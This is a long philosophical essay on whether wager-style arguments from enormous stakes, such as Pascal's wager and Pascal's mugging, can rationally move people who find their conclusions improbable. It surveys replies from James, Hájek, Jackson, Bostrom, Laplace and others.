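# Do arguments from vast stakes persuade people who find the conclusion implausible?

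## What a wager-style argument is and whom it is meant to move

A wager-style argument recommends an act or a belief because of the size of what is at stake, even if the claim behind it is improbable. The best-known example is Pascal's wager, found in the *Pensées*, the notes that the French mathematician Blaise Pascal (1623–1662) left for an unfinished defence of Christianity. Pascal argued that a person who doubts God's existence should commit to God anyway, because that person could gain an infinite reward and could lose only something finite. He did not try to prove there that God exists. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal's Wager* lists earlier versions of the reasoning, including one by the Muslim theologian Ghazali and close parallels by two writers in 1637 and 1638. In *Pascalian Expectations and Explorations*, the philosophers Hájek and Jackson also find it outside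 religion, in debates about nuclear policy, abortion, global warming, DNA research and artificial intelligence.

An ordinary argument for a surprising conclusion has to make the conclusion more believable before anyone acts on it. A wager-style argument is meant to work without that step, so its defenders can hope to persuade people to act even if the evidence has not convinced them. Surveys and experiments can test whether it does persuade them, but whether it should is a philosophical question that could have a different answer.

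### Credence, expected value and the wager's table

A person's credence in a claim is how probable they think it is, from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). Most people's credence that a fair coin will land heads is 0.5. The expected value of an option is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by that outcome's probability.

Hájek and Jackson illustrate this with a small bet. A coin lands heads and you win $10, or it lands tails and you lose $1. The expected value of taking the bet, in dollars, is

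(0.5 × 10) + (0.5 × −1) = 4.5

Declining is worth $0, so standard decision theory recommends the bet to anyone who cares only about the money and values every dollar equally. The $4.50 is the average over a long run of tosses, and no single toss pays that amount.

Now suppose the coin is bent and you think heads unlikely. If your credence in heads is p, the bet's expected value is 10p − (1 − p) dollars, which is positive whenever p is above 1/11, or about 9%. If the prize is $1,000, the bet is worth taking at any credence above 1/1,001. Each increase in the prize lowers the credence a person needs. For any finite prize, some credences are too small to justify the bet, but an infinite prize justifies it at any credence above zero.

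Pascal, in *Pensées*, gets there by stages. He first supposes that the chances are even and asks whether you would stake one life to win two. At even odds that is a fair bet. With three lives to win, refusing would be imprudent. Then he points out that the real prize is an eternity of happiness, and at that point the even odds no longer matter. All he needs is "a chance of gain against a finite number of chances of loss". Philosophers now usually set the argument out as a table, in which f₁, f₂ and f₃ stand for any finite values, good or bad:

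| | God exists (credence p) | God does not exist (credence 1 − p) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wager for God | ∞ | f₁ | ∞ |
| Wager against God | f₂ | f₃ | finite |

The top row equals (p × ∞) + ((1 − p) × f₁). Infinity multiplied by any positive number is still infinity, and adding or subtracting a finite amount leaves it unchanged, so the total is infinite. The bottom row, (p × f₂) + ((1 − p) × f₃), contains only finite numbers. Wagering for God therefore comes out ahead by the same amount whether p is 0.5 or 0.0001, the figure that Jackson, in *Pragmatic Arguments for Theism*, gives as an example of a low credence.

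This is why defenders of the wager can claim such a wide audience. In Hájek and Jackson's words, it "promised to catch in its net all possible rational agents", on the assumption that a rational person gives God's existence some positive probability. They add that a finite reward can be enough. Any real audience is finite, so someone in it has the lowest positive credence, and a reward large enough for that person is large enough for everyone else. If the most doubtful reader gives the claim a one-in-a-million chance, a gain more than 999,999 times the possible loss is enough. Arguments with finite stakes, such as lives or centuries, can therefore reach as wide an audience if the stakes are large enough.

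Pascal also answers the reader who would rather not bet: "You must wager. It is not optional." A person who never decides dies without having committed to God, and so faces the same possible outcomes as someone who refused.

Some later versions require more initial agreement. Rota's *A Better Version of Pascal's Wager* (2016) addresses people who give Christianity a credence of at least one-half, which excludes nearly everyone who finds it implausible. One objection to Pascal's own version is that rival gods may also offer infinite rewards. Chen and Rubio conclude in *Surreal Decisions* (2021) that the right bet would then depend on the person's credences after all.

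### Three things "persuade" can mean

Someone who says Pascal's argument persuaded them might mean that they now think God's existence more probable, that they have started going to church, or only that they have decided the matter deserves some thought. Evidence that an argument has one of these effects is not evidence that it has the others.

A person's credence should rise only with evidence, and the size of a reward is not evidence that the reward exists. Jackson separates epistemic reasons, which bear on whether a claim is true, from pragmatic reasons, which bear on a person's goals or wellbeing. For example, believing that you are smarter than average may raise your self-esteem, which gives you a pragmatic reason to believe it but doesn't make it more likely to be true. The wager relies entirely on pragmatic reasons, so a reader could accept every cell of the table without changing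 their credence, and the argument would be no weaker.

Pascal wants to change what the reader does, but writers on the wager disagree about what that involves. Jackson, in *Pascal's Wager for Christianity*, distinguishes a doxastic wager, which means believing in God or taking steps to come to believe, from an acceptance wager, which means acting as if God exists by praying, reading scripture or joining a congregation. The acceptance wager is easier to ask of a doubter, because people can decide to attend a service but cannot simply decide to be convinced.

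Pascal's imaginary opponent grants the argument but protests that he is "so made that [he] cannot believe". Pascal tells him to copy people who once had the same trouble, to take holy water and have masses said, and predicts that belief will follow. Jones (1998), in *Religious Conversion, Self-Deception, and Pascal's Wager*, describes the strategy as giving readers a desire to believe, in the hope that they will then put themselves in situations where belief will form. If credence eventually rises, it is because of months of practice and company, which the argument persuaded the person to start. A researcher who measured belief and churchgoing only once, at the end, could not tell this sequence from an ordinary conversion by evidence.

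Asking people to look into the matter is a smaller request. In the fragments printed as *Selections from Pascal's Pensées*, Pascal is gentle with doubters who search but furious with those who don't bother. He imagines an heir who finds the title-deeds to his house and neglects to examine them because they may be forged, and a prisoner who has one hour to learn whether he has been sentenced, enough time to get the sentence repealed, and spends it playing cards. He is content for people to leave Copernicus's theory unexamined, since the answer makes little difference to their lives. The stakes here are a reason to investigate, which takes a few hours of reading. If the rewards are finite, that matters a good deal, because an act that takes less effort is worth doing at a lower credence.

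*Pascal's Challenge*, an undated philosophical essay, argues that Pascal meant the wager only to get his gambling friends to consider the case for Christianity seriously. Robbins (2015), in *Pascal and the Therapy of Faith*, treats such inquiry as the first of four phases in Pascal's treatment of agnostic readers, and doubts that even this phase is sure to work, since Pascal never satisfactorily explains how a person could survive death. The reading in *Pascal's Challenge* fits the fragments about heirs and prisoners better than it fits the wager itself, where Pascal tells the reader that "you must give all". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy understands wagering for God as a way of life that continues until death, which involves much more than considering the case for Christianity.

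People can also move toward conversion without any visible change in behavior. Jackson lists steps that often come before a conversion: admitting that Christianity might be true, wanting it to be true, and granting that other people can be rational in committing to it. Someone could take all of these steps because of the wager and still not go to church.

### What it means to have no prior inclination

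Prior inclination is a person's readiness to take a claim seriously before hearing the argument, shown by their credence in the claim or their willingness to act on it. A person can lack this inclination because their credence is zero, because it is tiny, or because they are unwilling to act on the claim whatever their credence. How well the wager works differs in each case.

With a credence of exactly zero, the infinite reward drops out of the calculation, since the usual convention is that zero times infinity is zero. The choice then depends on f₁ and f₃, the values of the two lives in a world without God, and nothing in the argument makes the religious life the better one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that the wager gives strict atheists no reason to wager for God. Philosophers dispute whether a rational person may hold a credence of zero in something possible. Hájek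 and Jackson point out that a zero need not even express certainty. The probability that a radium atom decays at exactly noon is zero, yet it might decay then. In a questionnaire, some people who write "0" mean "impossible" and others mean "too small to bother with". The argument cannot work on the first group, but the second is exactly the group Pascal claims to reach.

The wager is therefore boldest when applied to people who think God's existence very unlikely. Jackson writes that it can move even someone who is quite confident there is no God to make a religious commitment. Many people resist the idea that a minute chance can govern a large decision. The sharpest form of this objection is Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment in which a stranger makes an unbelievable promise of a reward so large that expected value seems to require handing over your wallet.

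Other people have no credence to report. Pascal says that reason can decide nothing about God's existence, and Hájek and Jackson observe that if a person's probability is undefined, it can't be multiplied by the reward. If a survey requires a figure, these people will still give one, but it won't reflect a credence they hold.

Unwillingness to act is different from low credence. A person might give God's existence a probability of 0.3 and still not see a religious life as a real possibility, or what William James called a live option. *Pascal's Challenge* describes Pascal's intended readers in roughly these terms, as hardened gamblers who professed indifference to religion. But they were familiar with religion. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher James Franklin holds that worldly Parisians of 1660 gave serious probability only to Catholicism and atheism.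 Others think they knew of many more religions, but nobody suggests that they had never taken Catholicism seriously. If the wager persuaded such people, that would tell us little about how a similar argument works on someone who meets its central claim for the first time and finds it absurd.

### What a clean test would look like

Feezell (2009), in *Religious Ambiguity, Agnosticism, and Prudence*, writes that the wager has "an immediate intuitive appeal to ordinary people", and illustrates this with a student's remark. This is an impression, and it leaves open what those people believed beforehand, which matters because an argument for religion will sound sensible to many who are already religious.

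In a better test, researchers would record people's credence in some claim and their willingness to act on it, then keep only those who find it improbable. They would randomly assign these doubters to read versions of one argument that state the same probability but different stakes. Suppose a gamble costs a nonrefundable $1 and has a stated one-in-a-thousand chance of winning. Its expected value is −$0.90 with a $100 prize and +$9 with a $10,000 prize, so people who follow expected value will refuse the first and accept the second. If doubters accept both equally often, the larger stakes are not persuading them.

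Readers may not accept the probability they are given. One reader may take the mention of enormous stakes as a sign that someone has grounds for concern, and so think the claim more likely. Another may find the claim more suspicious because it promises so much. The researchers need to ask for each person's credence again after they read the argument. Someone who acts differently without changing their credence has responded as Pascal intended. If their credence has also gone up, the text may have affected them as ordinary evidence would. The study also needs a comparison group that reads no argument, because people selected for extreme answers tend to give milder ones the second time, even if nothing has persuaded them.

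Studies need to measure action and inquiry separately. Giving up real money or an afternoon is stronger evidence of willingness to act than ticking a box marked "likely to act". Recording who opens the further reading, and how long they spend on it, would show whether the argument had at least made them curious.

Credence is hard to measure, even with a careful method like the one in *On Prior Confidence and Belief Updating* (2024). After making a guess, participants face 101 choices between sticking to it and taking a chance of winning $3, which rises from 0% to 100% in one-point steps. The experimenters pay out on one choice picked at random, so participants have a reason to answer honestly. If a correct guess earns the same $3, the chance at which people give up their guess shows how confident they are in it. But a person whose credence is one in a thousand and a person whose credence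 is one in a billion both switch as soon as the alternative reaches 1%. The method can't distinguish between them, although the difference may decide whether a finite wager is worth taking.

Paying out a bet also requires finding out who was right. Researchers cannot settle a bet on the afterlife at the end of an experiment, and nobody could collect on a bet about human extinction. Researchers can offer real money for modest stakes, but they can only describe vast ones and ask people what they would do.

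## Whether Pascal's wager should move someone who finds God improbable

### An unbeliever who accepts the argument

Pascal's imaginary opponent admits that the reasoning is sound and asks whether there is any way to find out how the wager will turn out. Pascal refers him to "Scripture and the rest". When the man still cannot believe, Pascal blames his passions and prescribes holy water and masses to weaken them, rather than offering more proofs or a larger prize.

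Pascal advises the unbeliever to attend masses as a way of coming to believe, and so concedes that the wager alone will not change what the man believes. The routine might, but only if he is willing to begin, and someone who thinks masses absurd would have to attend them for months because of a calculation.

Pascal's word for the routine's effect on the unbeliever is *abêtira*, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy translates literally as "will make you a beast". An English translator softened this to "deaden your acuteness". Anderson and Collette (2018), in *Wagering With and Without Pascal*, take Pascal to mean that belief will become mechanical, like the habit of a parrot he describes elsewhere, which wipes its beak even when the beak is clean.

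The philosopher Daniel Garber reads Pascal's religious regimen more generously. He thinks it lets people appreciate evidence for God that they could not appreciate from outside, but he recognizes that other regimens seem to work too. T. M. Luhrmann, who joined in occult rites in England to study the people who practised them, began to feel magical power flowing through her body and to sense that the ancient gods were real. A doubter who knows this in advance has a reason to distrust any conviction the regimen produces. Garber says that from where he now stands, the procedure looks too much like deliberate self-delusion.

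The worry is worst for people who find God improbable, since they think the regimen will probably replace a true belief with a false one. Anderson and Collette answer that Pascal's regimen only helps people assent to what they have already recognized as reasonable. This may be right about Pascal, but it helps only readers who already recognize belief in God as reasonable. In *Salvaging Pascal's Wager*, Jackson and Rogers (2019) instead suggest adjusting the calculation by subtracting a penalty for breaking a rule about honest belief and multiplying the reward by the chance that the attempt to convert will succeed. Neither adjustment matters in Pascal's table, because the reward there is infinite. If the reward is finite, both raise the credence a person needs before the wager is worth taking.

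### James on live and dead options

The American philosopher and psychologist William James doubted that most unbelievers would even start taking holy water, as Pascal advised. In his 1896 lecture *The Will to Believe*, he calls a hypothesis live if it strikes a person as a real possibility and dead if it does not. Liveness therefore depends on the person, and James measures it by their willingness to act. A live option is a choice between two live hypotheses. He expected his audience to find "be an agnostic or be a Christian" a live option and "be a theosophist or be a Mohammedan" a dead one.

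William James argues that Pascal's offer is not a live option for anyone who lacks "some pre-existing tendency to believe in masses and holy water". He says that no Turk ever took up masses and holy water because of the wager, and that it leaves Protestants like his listeners unmoved. James then imagines a letter from the Mahdi, the redeemer many Muslims expect. The Mahdi promises infinite happiness to those who acknowledge him, threatens to cut everyone else off from the light of the sun, and asks the reader to weigh an infinite gain against a finite sacrifice. The Mahdi's reasoning is the same as Pascal's, but James says of himself and his audience that "no tendency to act on it exists in us to any degree."

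James is partly predicting how people respond to arguments. He completes the prediction a few pages later, saying that Pascal's argument becomes "a regular clincher" for a person whose hopes, fears and loyalties have already been pulling toward the Church. The same text should therefore strongly affect people who already lean toward its conclusion and have no effect on people who don't.

James offers little evidence for the prediction. His remark about Turks is an assertion, and the Protestants in his example already believe in God. They cannot take a Catholic means of salvation seriously, so we can learn little from their indifference about people who find God improbable. The prediction also risks circularity. If willingness to act is the measure of liveness, anyone who acts on the wager has shown that the option was live for them, and no convert could count against James. The claim becomes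 testable only if researchers measure willingness before people hear the argument, as the word "pre-existing" seems to suggest.

James also makes a normative claim. He says our "passional nature" (roughly, our hopes, fears and commitments) may lawfully settle a choice that the intellect cannot, so long as the choice is live, unavoidable and momentous. He tells listeners for whom religion could not possibly be true that they "need go no farther". This limits who has his permission to believe ahead of the evidence, but it does not show that the others are right to refuse. His account of why hypotheses become dead to people counts against that conclusion, because he attributes much of the deadness to prejudice, imitation and the pressure of one's "caste and set". If the Mahdi's claim is dead for a Harvard professor because of where the professor grew up, its deadness is no evidence that the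 claim is false. A defender of Pascal could accept everything James says about psychology and reply that the unmoved reader is making a mistake.

Brown (1996), in *William James's Will to Believe Revisited*, gives reasons for keeping the normative claim narrow. Critics have long accused James of licensing wishful thinking. Brown replies that James's lecture defends people who already believe, or lean toward believing, and whose belief is under threat. It does not recommend creating beliefs from nothing. In an 1899 letter about the lecture, James described the attitude he had in mind as directed "towards a belief already there". His example of a chemist who finds a hypothesis live enough to spend a year testing it fits this reading less well, but the letter is hard to reconcile with a broader one. If Brown is right, James was not advising people without any religious inclination, so the lecture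 gives them neither permission to believe nor an excuse for ignoring Pascal.

### Credences that block the calculation

James's dead hypothesis "refuses to scintillate with any credibility at all", which might describe a credence of zero. At zero, the infinite reward adds nothing to the expected value of believing, so a strict atheist can reject the wager, as Graham Oppy and other philosophers have pointed out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sketches two ways to defend such a credence. An atheist might hold that the idea of an all-knowing, all-powerful and perfectly good being is contradictory, or that rationality requires only that a person's probabilities be consistent with each other. Assigning zero to God's existence and one to his nonexistence meets that requirement.

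The usual reply is that it is dogmatic to be certain that God does not exist. Hájek and Jackson compare Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above two is the sum of two primes, which nobody had proved or refuted when they wrote. The conjecture is either necessarily true or necessarily false, yet it would be rash to be completely certain either way. They think the same caution applies to God, even if God's existence is either necessary or impossible. Their point is strong against an atheist whose certainty comes from a general sense that religion is silly. An atheist who claims to have found a contradiction in the idea of God has a better case, though few people should be completely sure that their philosophical proof has no mistake.

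Pascal also has arguments that don't depend on how probable the reader thinks God is. He begins by saying that if you wager for God and lose, "you lose nothing". If that were so, wagering would be at least as good as refusing in every case and better in one, so anyone who thought God merely possible would have a reason to wager. But the opponent objects that he may be staking too much, and he is right that a lifetime of religious observance requires sacrifices. At the end of the passage, Pascal promises a gain in this life, since the wagerer will become faithful, humble, grateful and generous. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that this version is valid even for someone who thinks God's existence impossible. It is also no longer a wager-style argument, because it relies on the claim that religious people live better lives, which a doubter can examine in the ordinary way.

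Many people who find God improbable would not commit to an exact figure. Hájek and Jackson ask how likely it is that your neighbor has a can of tuna in the pantry. Hardly anyone would answer 0.6432, and some would not even say whether the chance is above one-half. Suppose a doubter's credence in God is similarly vague and covers everything from 0 to 0.05. The wager has infinite expected value at every point in that range except zero, where it is worth only whatever a religious life is worth in a world without God. Hájek has argued that the wager fails for this person because the calculation gives no single answer. Susanna Rinard replies that if it is irrational to give a possible God a credence of exactly zero, it is also irrational to have a range that includes zero. If the doubter's range started at one in a billion instead, the expected value would be infinite throughout.

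Rinard's reply does not apply to people whose probability for God's existence is undefined, because they have no range to correct. That may be the most natural position for someone who has never considered the question, but it is awkward to maintain, since anyone who calls God improbable has already begun to assign a probability.

### Rival gods

A doubter can also give God some chance of existing and ask why that should lead them to a Catholic mass. In 1746 the French philosopher Denis Diderot remarked that an imam could use Pascal's reasoning just as well. Other religions promise infinite rewards too, and some threaten people who choose the wrong one. James Cargile later imagined a god for every real number, each of whom likes contemplating that number more than anything else. Gregory Mougin and Elliott Sober suggested undiscovered laws of nature that give atheists eternal pleasure after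 death and theists eternal pain. Jackson and Rogers show that once such possibilities are included, every choice, including atheism, has some chance of an infinite gain and some chance of an infinite loss, and the sum of the two is undefined.

George Schlesinger proposed breaking ties between options with infinite expected value by choosing the one most likely to yield the infinite reward. Anyone who uses this rule needs reasons to think some gods are more likely than others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports two suggestions, that outlandish gods have no tradition behind them and that an absolutely perfect God is a simpler hypothesis than a God with particular tastes. Both might rule out Cargile's gods, but neither obviously makes Christianity more likely than Islam, or the reverse.

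Jackson and Rogers turn the tie-breaker into a method. They assume that nobody can enjoy infinite happiness at any one moment, so that an infinite reward is a finite amount of happiness per year that never stops. They multiply each worldview's yearly rewards and penalties by the person's credence in it, let the number of years grow, and look at the ratio that the totals approach. Their example is an invented man named Peter, who is choosing between simplified versions of eight worldviews:

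| Worldview | Peter's credence | Yearly reward for choosing it, if true | Yearly penalty for not choosing it, if true | Duration | Relative value of choosing it in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atheism | 0.50 | 10 | 10 | 100 years | 2 |
| Universalism (everyone is saved) | 0.20 | 10 | 0 | endless | 2 |
| Plato's afterlife | 0.10 | 10 | 10 | 10,000 years | 2 |
| Buddhism | 0.10 | 10 | 10 | 100 trillion years | 2 |
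| Mormonism | 0.03 | 10 | 10 | endless | 4 |
| Hinduism | 0.03 | 10 | 10 | endless | 4 |
| Islam | 0.03 | 10 | 20 | endless | 5 |
| Christianity | 0.01 | 10 | 20 | endless | 3 |

Over a single year, atheism is much the best choice, because Peter thinks it is by far the most likely worldview. As the number of years grows, every worldview with a time limit stops mattering. Choosing Islam then has a yearly value of 1.5: 2 from universalism, which rewards everyone, plus 0.3 from Islam, minus 0.3 each for Mormonism and Hinduism and 0.2 for Christianity. Choosing atheism has a yearly value of 0.6. Peter should therefore become a Muslim, even though he gives Islam a credence of 3%.

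Infinite stakes can therefore still guide a choice in a world of many gods, as Jackson and Rogers wanted to show. But the recommendation depends on small differences between low credences. If Peter raised his credence in Christianity from 1% to 4% and lowered his credence in atheism to match, Christianity would score 1.2 and Islam 0.9, and he should be baptized instead. Someone who finds all these religions improbable, and knows little about most of them, has no good basis for telling 1% from 4%. So although the method in principle gives this person a reason to become religious, in practice it gives them a reason to find out which religion is most likely, and that may not be Pascal's.

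### Tossing a coin for God

Antony Duff and Alan Hájek argued that a doubter can accept all of Pascal's premises and still have no reason to wager for God. Suppose you toss a coin and resolve to wager for God only if it lands heads. You have halved your chance of the infinite reward, but half of infinity is infinity, so the toss has the same expected value as wagering outright. The same is true if you make your conversion depend on a lottery ticket. Philosophers call such plans mixed strategies. Even going out for a hamburger has infinite expected value, since there is some small chance that a person eating a hamburger will one day come to God. If every course of action has infinite expected value, the wager gives nobody a reason to choose one over another.

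Someone who only partly disbelieves Pascal's assumptions still faces the problem. In an argument he calls Pascal's Revenge, Hájek points out that if you give even a tiny probability to Pascal being right about everything, multiplying that probability by infinity still gives infinity. All your options are then tied, including those that have nothing to do with religion.

Bradley Monton tried to save the wager by asking what happens after the coin lands tails. You are back where you began, with the same reason to toss again, and if you keep tossing you will get heads eventually. Another philosopher, Robertson, answered in 2012 with a series of dice that have 4 sides, then 9, then 16 and so on, where only a 1 commits you to God. The chance that you never roll a 1 is

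3/4 × 8/9 × 15/16 × … = 1/2

so you could follow this plan forever and have an even chance of never wagering.

The simpler reply is to deny that the options were ever equal. Jackson and Rogers describe two heavens that are identical except that you have a 0.000001 chance of entering one and a 0.999999 chance of entering the other. Anyone would prefer the second, so a theory on which they are equally good is wrong. Anderson and Collette reach the same conclusion by starting with a finite heaven. Tossing a coin to decide whether to wager is clearly worse than wagering directly if heaven lasts 10,000 years, or 10,001, or 10,002. It would be strange if the coin toss became just as good once heaven lasted forever.

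These examples seem decisive against the hamburger argument, but the repair fits poorly with Pascal's theology. Pascal held that adding one to infinity changes nothing, which suits the idea that nothing could be better than salvation. Hájek and Jackson explain that it is hard to keep this idea and also hold that half a chance of salvation is worth less than a whole one. Most people who find God improbable will not care about Pascal's theology, so for them the mixed-strategy objection is a fault in the arithmetic that philosophers can probably fix, and not much of a reason to ignore the wager.

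### What a finite reward has to be worth

A large finite reward avoids this arithmetic altogether. Suppose the least credulous listener has a credence of one in a million that God exists, and that wagering costs 100 units of whatever the listener values. If the listener pays that cost whether or not God exists, the reward R must satisfy

(1/1,000,000) × R > 100

so it has to be worth more than 100 million units. If R is instead the net gain after the cost, the threshold is 99,999,900. The coin toss now loses its appeal. With a reward of 200 million units, wagering outright is worth 200 − 100 = 100 units on average, and tossing a coin first is worth only 50.

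If a unit is one good day, 100 million of them would last about 274,000 years. That is much less than any traditional heaven offers, so a preacher could easily name a sufficient reward. However, a lifetime's commitment would mean giving up more than a hundred good days. If it meant giving up 10,000, the reward would have to exceed 10 billion good days, or about 27 million years.

The argument's weak point is the listener's credence. Few people could say whether they put the chance that God exists at one in a million or one in a trillion, but at one in a trillion the required reward in the original example rises from 100 million units to 100 trillion. A listener may also deny that value can keep growing like this, and Hájek and Jackson note that some decision theorists put an upper limit on how good any outcome can be. If the limit were 50 million units, a listener who put the chance at one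 in a million would have no reason to give up 100 units for heaven, however long it lasted.

Rota's version of the wager avoids these difficulties by requiring a credence in Christianity of at least one-half, but this excludes the audience that Pascal most wanted to reach. At a credence of one-half, sacrificing 100 units is worthwhile for a reward of only a little over 200. The argument therefore hardly depends on vast stakes, and a reader does not need to trust any calculation with tiny probabilities.

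### The wager as part of a larger case

Anderson and Collette think Pascal intended this. They examine the wager alone, with the regimen, and as part of the defence of Christianity that Pascal was writing, and they conclude that only the last version survives the standard objections. Much of the *Pensées* consists of what Pascal considered evidence. He argues that Christ fulfilled Old Testament prophecies, which no other religion can match. He also argues that only Christianity accounts for both the greatness and the wretchedness of human beings, and so cures pride without causing despair. He even treats the foolishness of people who refuse to look for God as a small piece of evidence that God exists.

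On this reading, the reference to "Scripture and the rest" is central to the dialogue because it sends the unbeliever to evidence before the regimen begins. Pascal's statement that reason can decide nothing would mean only that nobody can strictly demonstrate God's existence. The evidence makes Christianity likelier than its rivals, which answers the objection that an imam could offer the same wager. It also makes belief reasonable, which answers the complaint that the wagerer is just greedy. The wager then gives a further, practical reason to people who already have ordinary reasons to believe. Anderson and Collette accept that "the successful wager is a boring wager", in which infinite reward plays no important part.

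This is plausible as history but not certain, because Pascal left his notes in disorder and wrote far more about infinity than about Scripture in the wager passage. Anderson and Collette say that the wager fails without convincing proofs. They consider the argument from prophecy rather weak, since the prophecies seem to point to Christ mainly to people who already accept him. If they are right, someone who has looked at Pascal's evidence and still finds Christianity improbable has no reason to wager.

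### When the evidence leaves room for belief

The most developed recent defence of believing for Pascal's reasons requires less evidence than this. Jackson (2021), in *A Permissivist Defense of Pascal's Wager*, starts from permissivism, the view that the same evidence can make more than one attitude reasonable. For example, a juror with inconclusive evidence might reasonably either believe that the defendant is guilty or suspend judgment. Jackson argues that if permissivism is true of anything, it is probably true of God's existence, because there is a long record of arguments on both sides and many informed people disagree. She does not try to prove permissivism itself.

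Two objections then look weaker. The first is the unbeliever's own complaint that people cannot believe at will. Philosophers often cite William Alston's example that you could not believe the United States is still a British colony even if someone offered you $500 million to do so. Jackson replies that you couldn't because the claim is obviously false, and that matters are different when a person is torn. She quotes Peter van Inwagen, who recalled a period before his conversion when he could switch at will between seeing the universe as self-sufficient and seeing it as dependent on something else, much as people switch between seeing a duck and a rabbit in the same drawing. Even people who cannot switch so easily can focus on the evidence on one side and deliberate from there.

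The other objection is that believing for the sake of a reward is irrational. Jackson answers that if the evidence permits both belief and agnosticism, a person may choose belief for a practical reason without going against the evidence. James's view was similar, but his test was whether a person is willing to act, which may depend on upbringing. Jackson's test, whether the person's evidence permits belief, is a better guide to whether believing would be a mistake.

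Jackson says that she is writing for people to whom God's existence is a live possibility given what they know, and that some people's evidence may count so strongly against God that they could not rationally believe. She suggests that those whose evidence still permits agnosticism could first become agnostics, then gather more evidence and try over a longer period to become believers. In *Faithfully Taking Pascal's Wager*, Jackson (2023) adds that a wagerer whose credence is too low for faith can still hope that God exists, and that hope can also justify a commitment.

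Her defence is about belief, however. As Jackson notes, neither objection is a problem for someone who only acts as if God exists. A person who gives God one chance in a million can start praying and going to services without deceiving themselves or changing their mind. Whether they should depends on whether the size of the reward alone justifies acting on so small a chance.

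## Pascal's mugging and whether tiny chances of vast payoffs may be refused

If a large enough finite payoff can make up for any credence above zero, however low, then a liar can take your money by inventing such a payoff. In *Pascal's Mugging*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) imagined a stranger who demands five dollars and threatens to use "magic powers from outside the Matrix" to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people if you refuse.

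The arrows are a notation for very large numbers. 3↑3 is 3 cubed, or 27. 3↑↑3 is 3 to the power of 27, which is 7,625,597,484,987. 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of exponents with that many threes in it. 3↑↑↑↑3, with a fourth arrow, is much larger still.

Yudkowsky, who writes about artificial intelligence, chose 3↑↑↑↑3 because it is short to write down. Under Solomonoff induction, a formal version of Occam's razor, a hypothesis becomes less probable as its shortest description gets longer. The stranger can therefore raise his threat from a thousand people to 3↑↑↑↑3 without making it much less probable. Multiplying 3↑↑↑↑3 by a decimal with as many zeros after the point as the Bible has letters, followed by a 1, would still leave a vast number. Yudkowsky worried that an AI built to follow such calculations would pay, whereas a person would laugh at the threat. He would refuse too, though he could not say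 what was wrong with the reasoning: "I'd sooner question my grasp of 'rationality' than give five dollars".

Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal's mugging*, replaced the threat with a promise. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Pascal for his wallet and offers to bring back double its contents tomorrow, then ten times. Pascal puts the chance that the mugger will keep his word at 1 in 1,000, so the mugger raises the offer to 2,000 times. Pascal sensibly still refuses, because the wallet holds 10 livres and a man who might conceivably return with 100 is much less likely to return with 20,000.

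The mugger then claims to be an Operator of the Seventh Dimension, whose magic can supply any finite amount of happiness. Pascal's credence that he has such powers is one in a quadrillion. His credence that the mugger has them and will also keep any promise he makes, however extravagant, is one in 10 quadrillion. The 10 livres are worth one happy day to Pascal, so a promise of 10 quadrillion happy days would be a fair bet. The mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion. The expected gain, in happy days, is

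(1/10 quadrillion × 1,000 quadrillion) − 1 = 99

Pascal finds no flaw in the mathematics and hands over his wallet. His doubts about infinite values don't help him, because everything the mugger offers is finite.

The mugger wins because Pascal names his credence first. If the wallet is worth c and Pascal's credence is p, any promise larger than c/p makes the deal look worthwhile. If Pascal had said one in 10³⁰, a promise of 10³² happy days would have produced the same expected gain of 99. Hiller and Hasan (2023), in *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger*, compare this to a contest to name the higher number, which whoever goes second can always win.

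### Replies that lower the probability

Pascal's remark about the 20,000 livres suggests a way out. If his credence falls at least as fast as the promise grows, the mugger gains nothing by promising more. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace had used this idea against Pascal's wager in his *Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (1814). He imagined an urn of n numbered tickets and a witness who announces that someone has drawn the highest number, which the witness has an interest in making people believe. An honest witness would announce that number only if it came up, which has a chance of 1/n. Laplace supposed that a liar would choose it half the time. If the chance that the witness is lying was q to begin with, the chance that the announcement is true is

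(1 − q) / (1 − q + nq/2)

With 1,000 tickets and a witness who lies one time in ten, the probability is less than 2%. Suppose the number of tickets is instead the number of happy days someone promises you. Multiplying a promise of 1,000 days by its probability gives about 17.7 days, and the result never exceeds 18 however many days are promised. For a stranger in an alley who has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being honest, it never exceeds about 0.002 days, which is worth much less than the wallet.

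Baumann (2009), in *Counting on numbers*, points out that Bostrom's mugger never disputes Pascal's remark that larger promises deserve less trust. *Pascal's Mugging as an epistemic problem*, a forum post, replies that a bigger promise is no harder for the mugger to keep, because he now claims magic powers, and someone with magic powers can deliver a quadrillion days of life as easily as one.

That answers a doubt about the mugger's ability, but Laplace's argument is about his motives. A liar has good reason to name an enormous sum, whereas an honest magician might have named any sum. The argument depends on Laplace's assumption that honest promises are spread evenly over all possible sizes. If honest magicians also tend to name whatever sum will persuade, a huge promise is no longer strong evidence of lying, and Pascal's credence stops falling.

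Hiller and Hasan add that someone who could hand out quadrillions of happy days would hardly need a stranger's wallet, so the request is evidence that the mugger lacks this power. This is surely right, but it applies equally to large and small promises. The mugger can therefore offset a thousandfold loss of credibility by promising a thousand times more.

Wikipedia's article *Pascal's mugging* credits another reply to the economist Robin Hanson, who suggested it in a comment on Yudkowsky's post. If one person controls the fate of N others, only about one person in N can be in that position. Before you look at any evidence, your chance of being that person is therefore about 1/N. Multiplying N lives by 1/N leaves one life, which you still have to multiply by the chance that the stranger's story is true. The 1/N discount is usually called the leverage penalty.

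Yudkowsky later objected that the penalty is too strong. Someone who began with a credence of one in 3↑↑↑↑3 could not collect enough evidence in a lifetime to take the stranger seriously, even if he snapped his fingers and the sky split open. The penalty also fits Yudkowsky's threat most naturally, because that threat involves many people. Bostrom's mugger promises all the happy days to Pascal himself, so a defender would have to extend the penalty from people to moments of experience.

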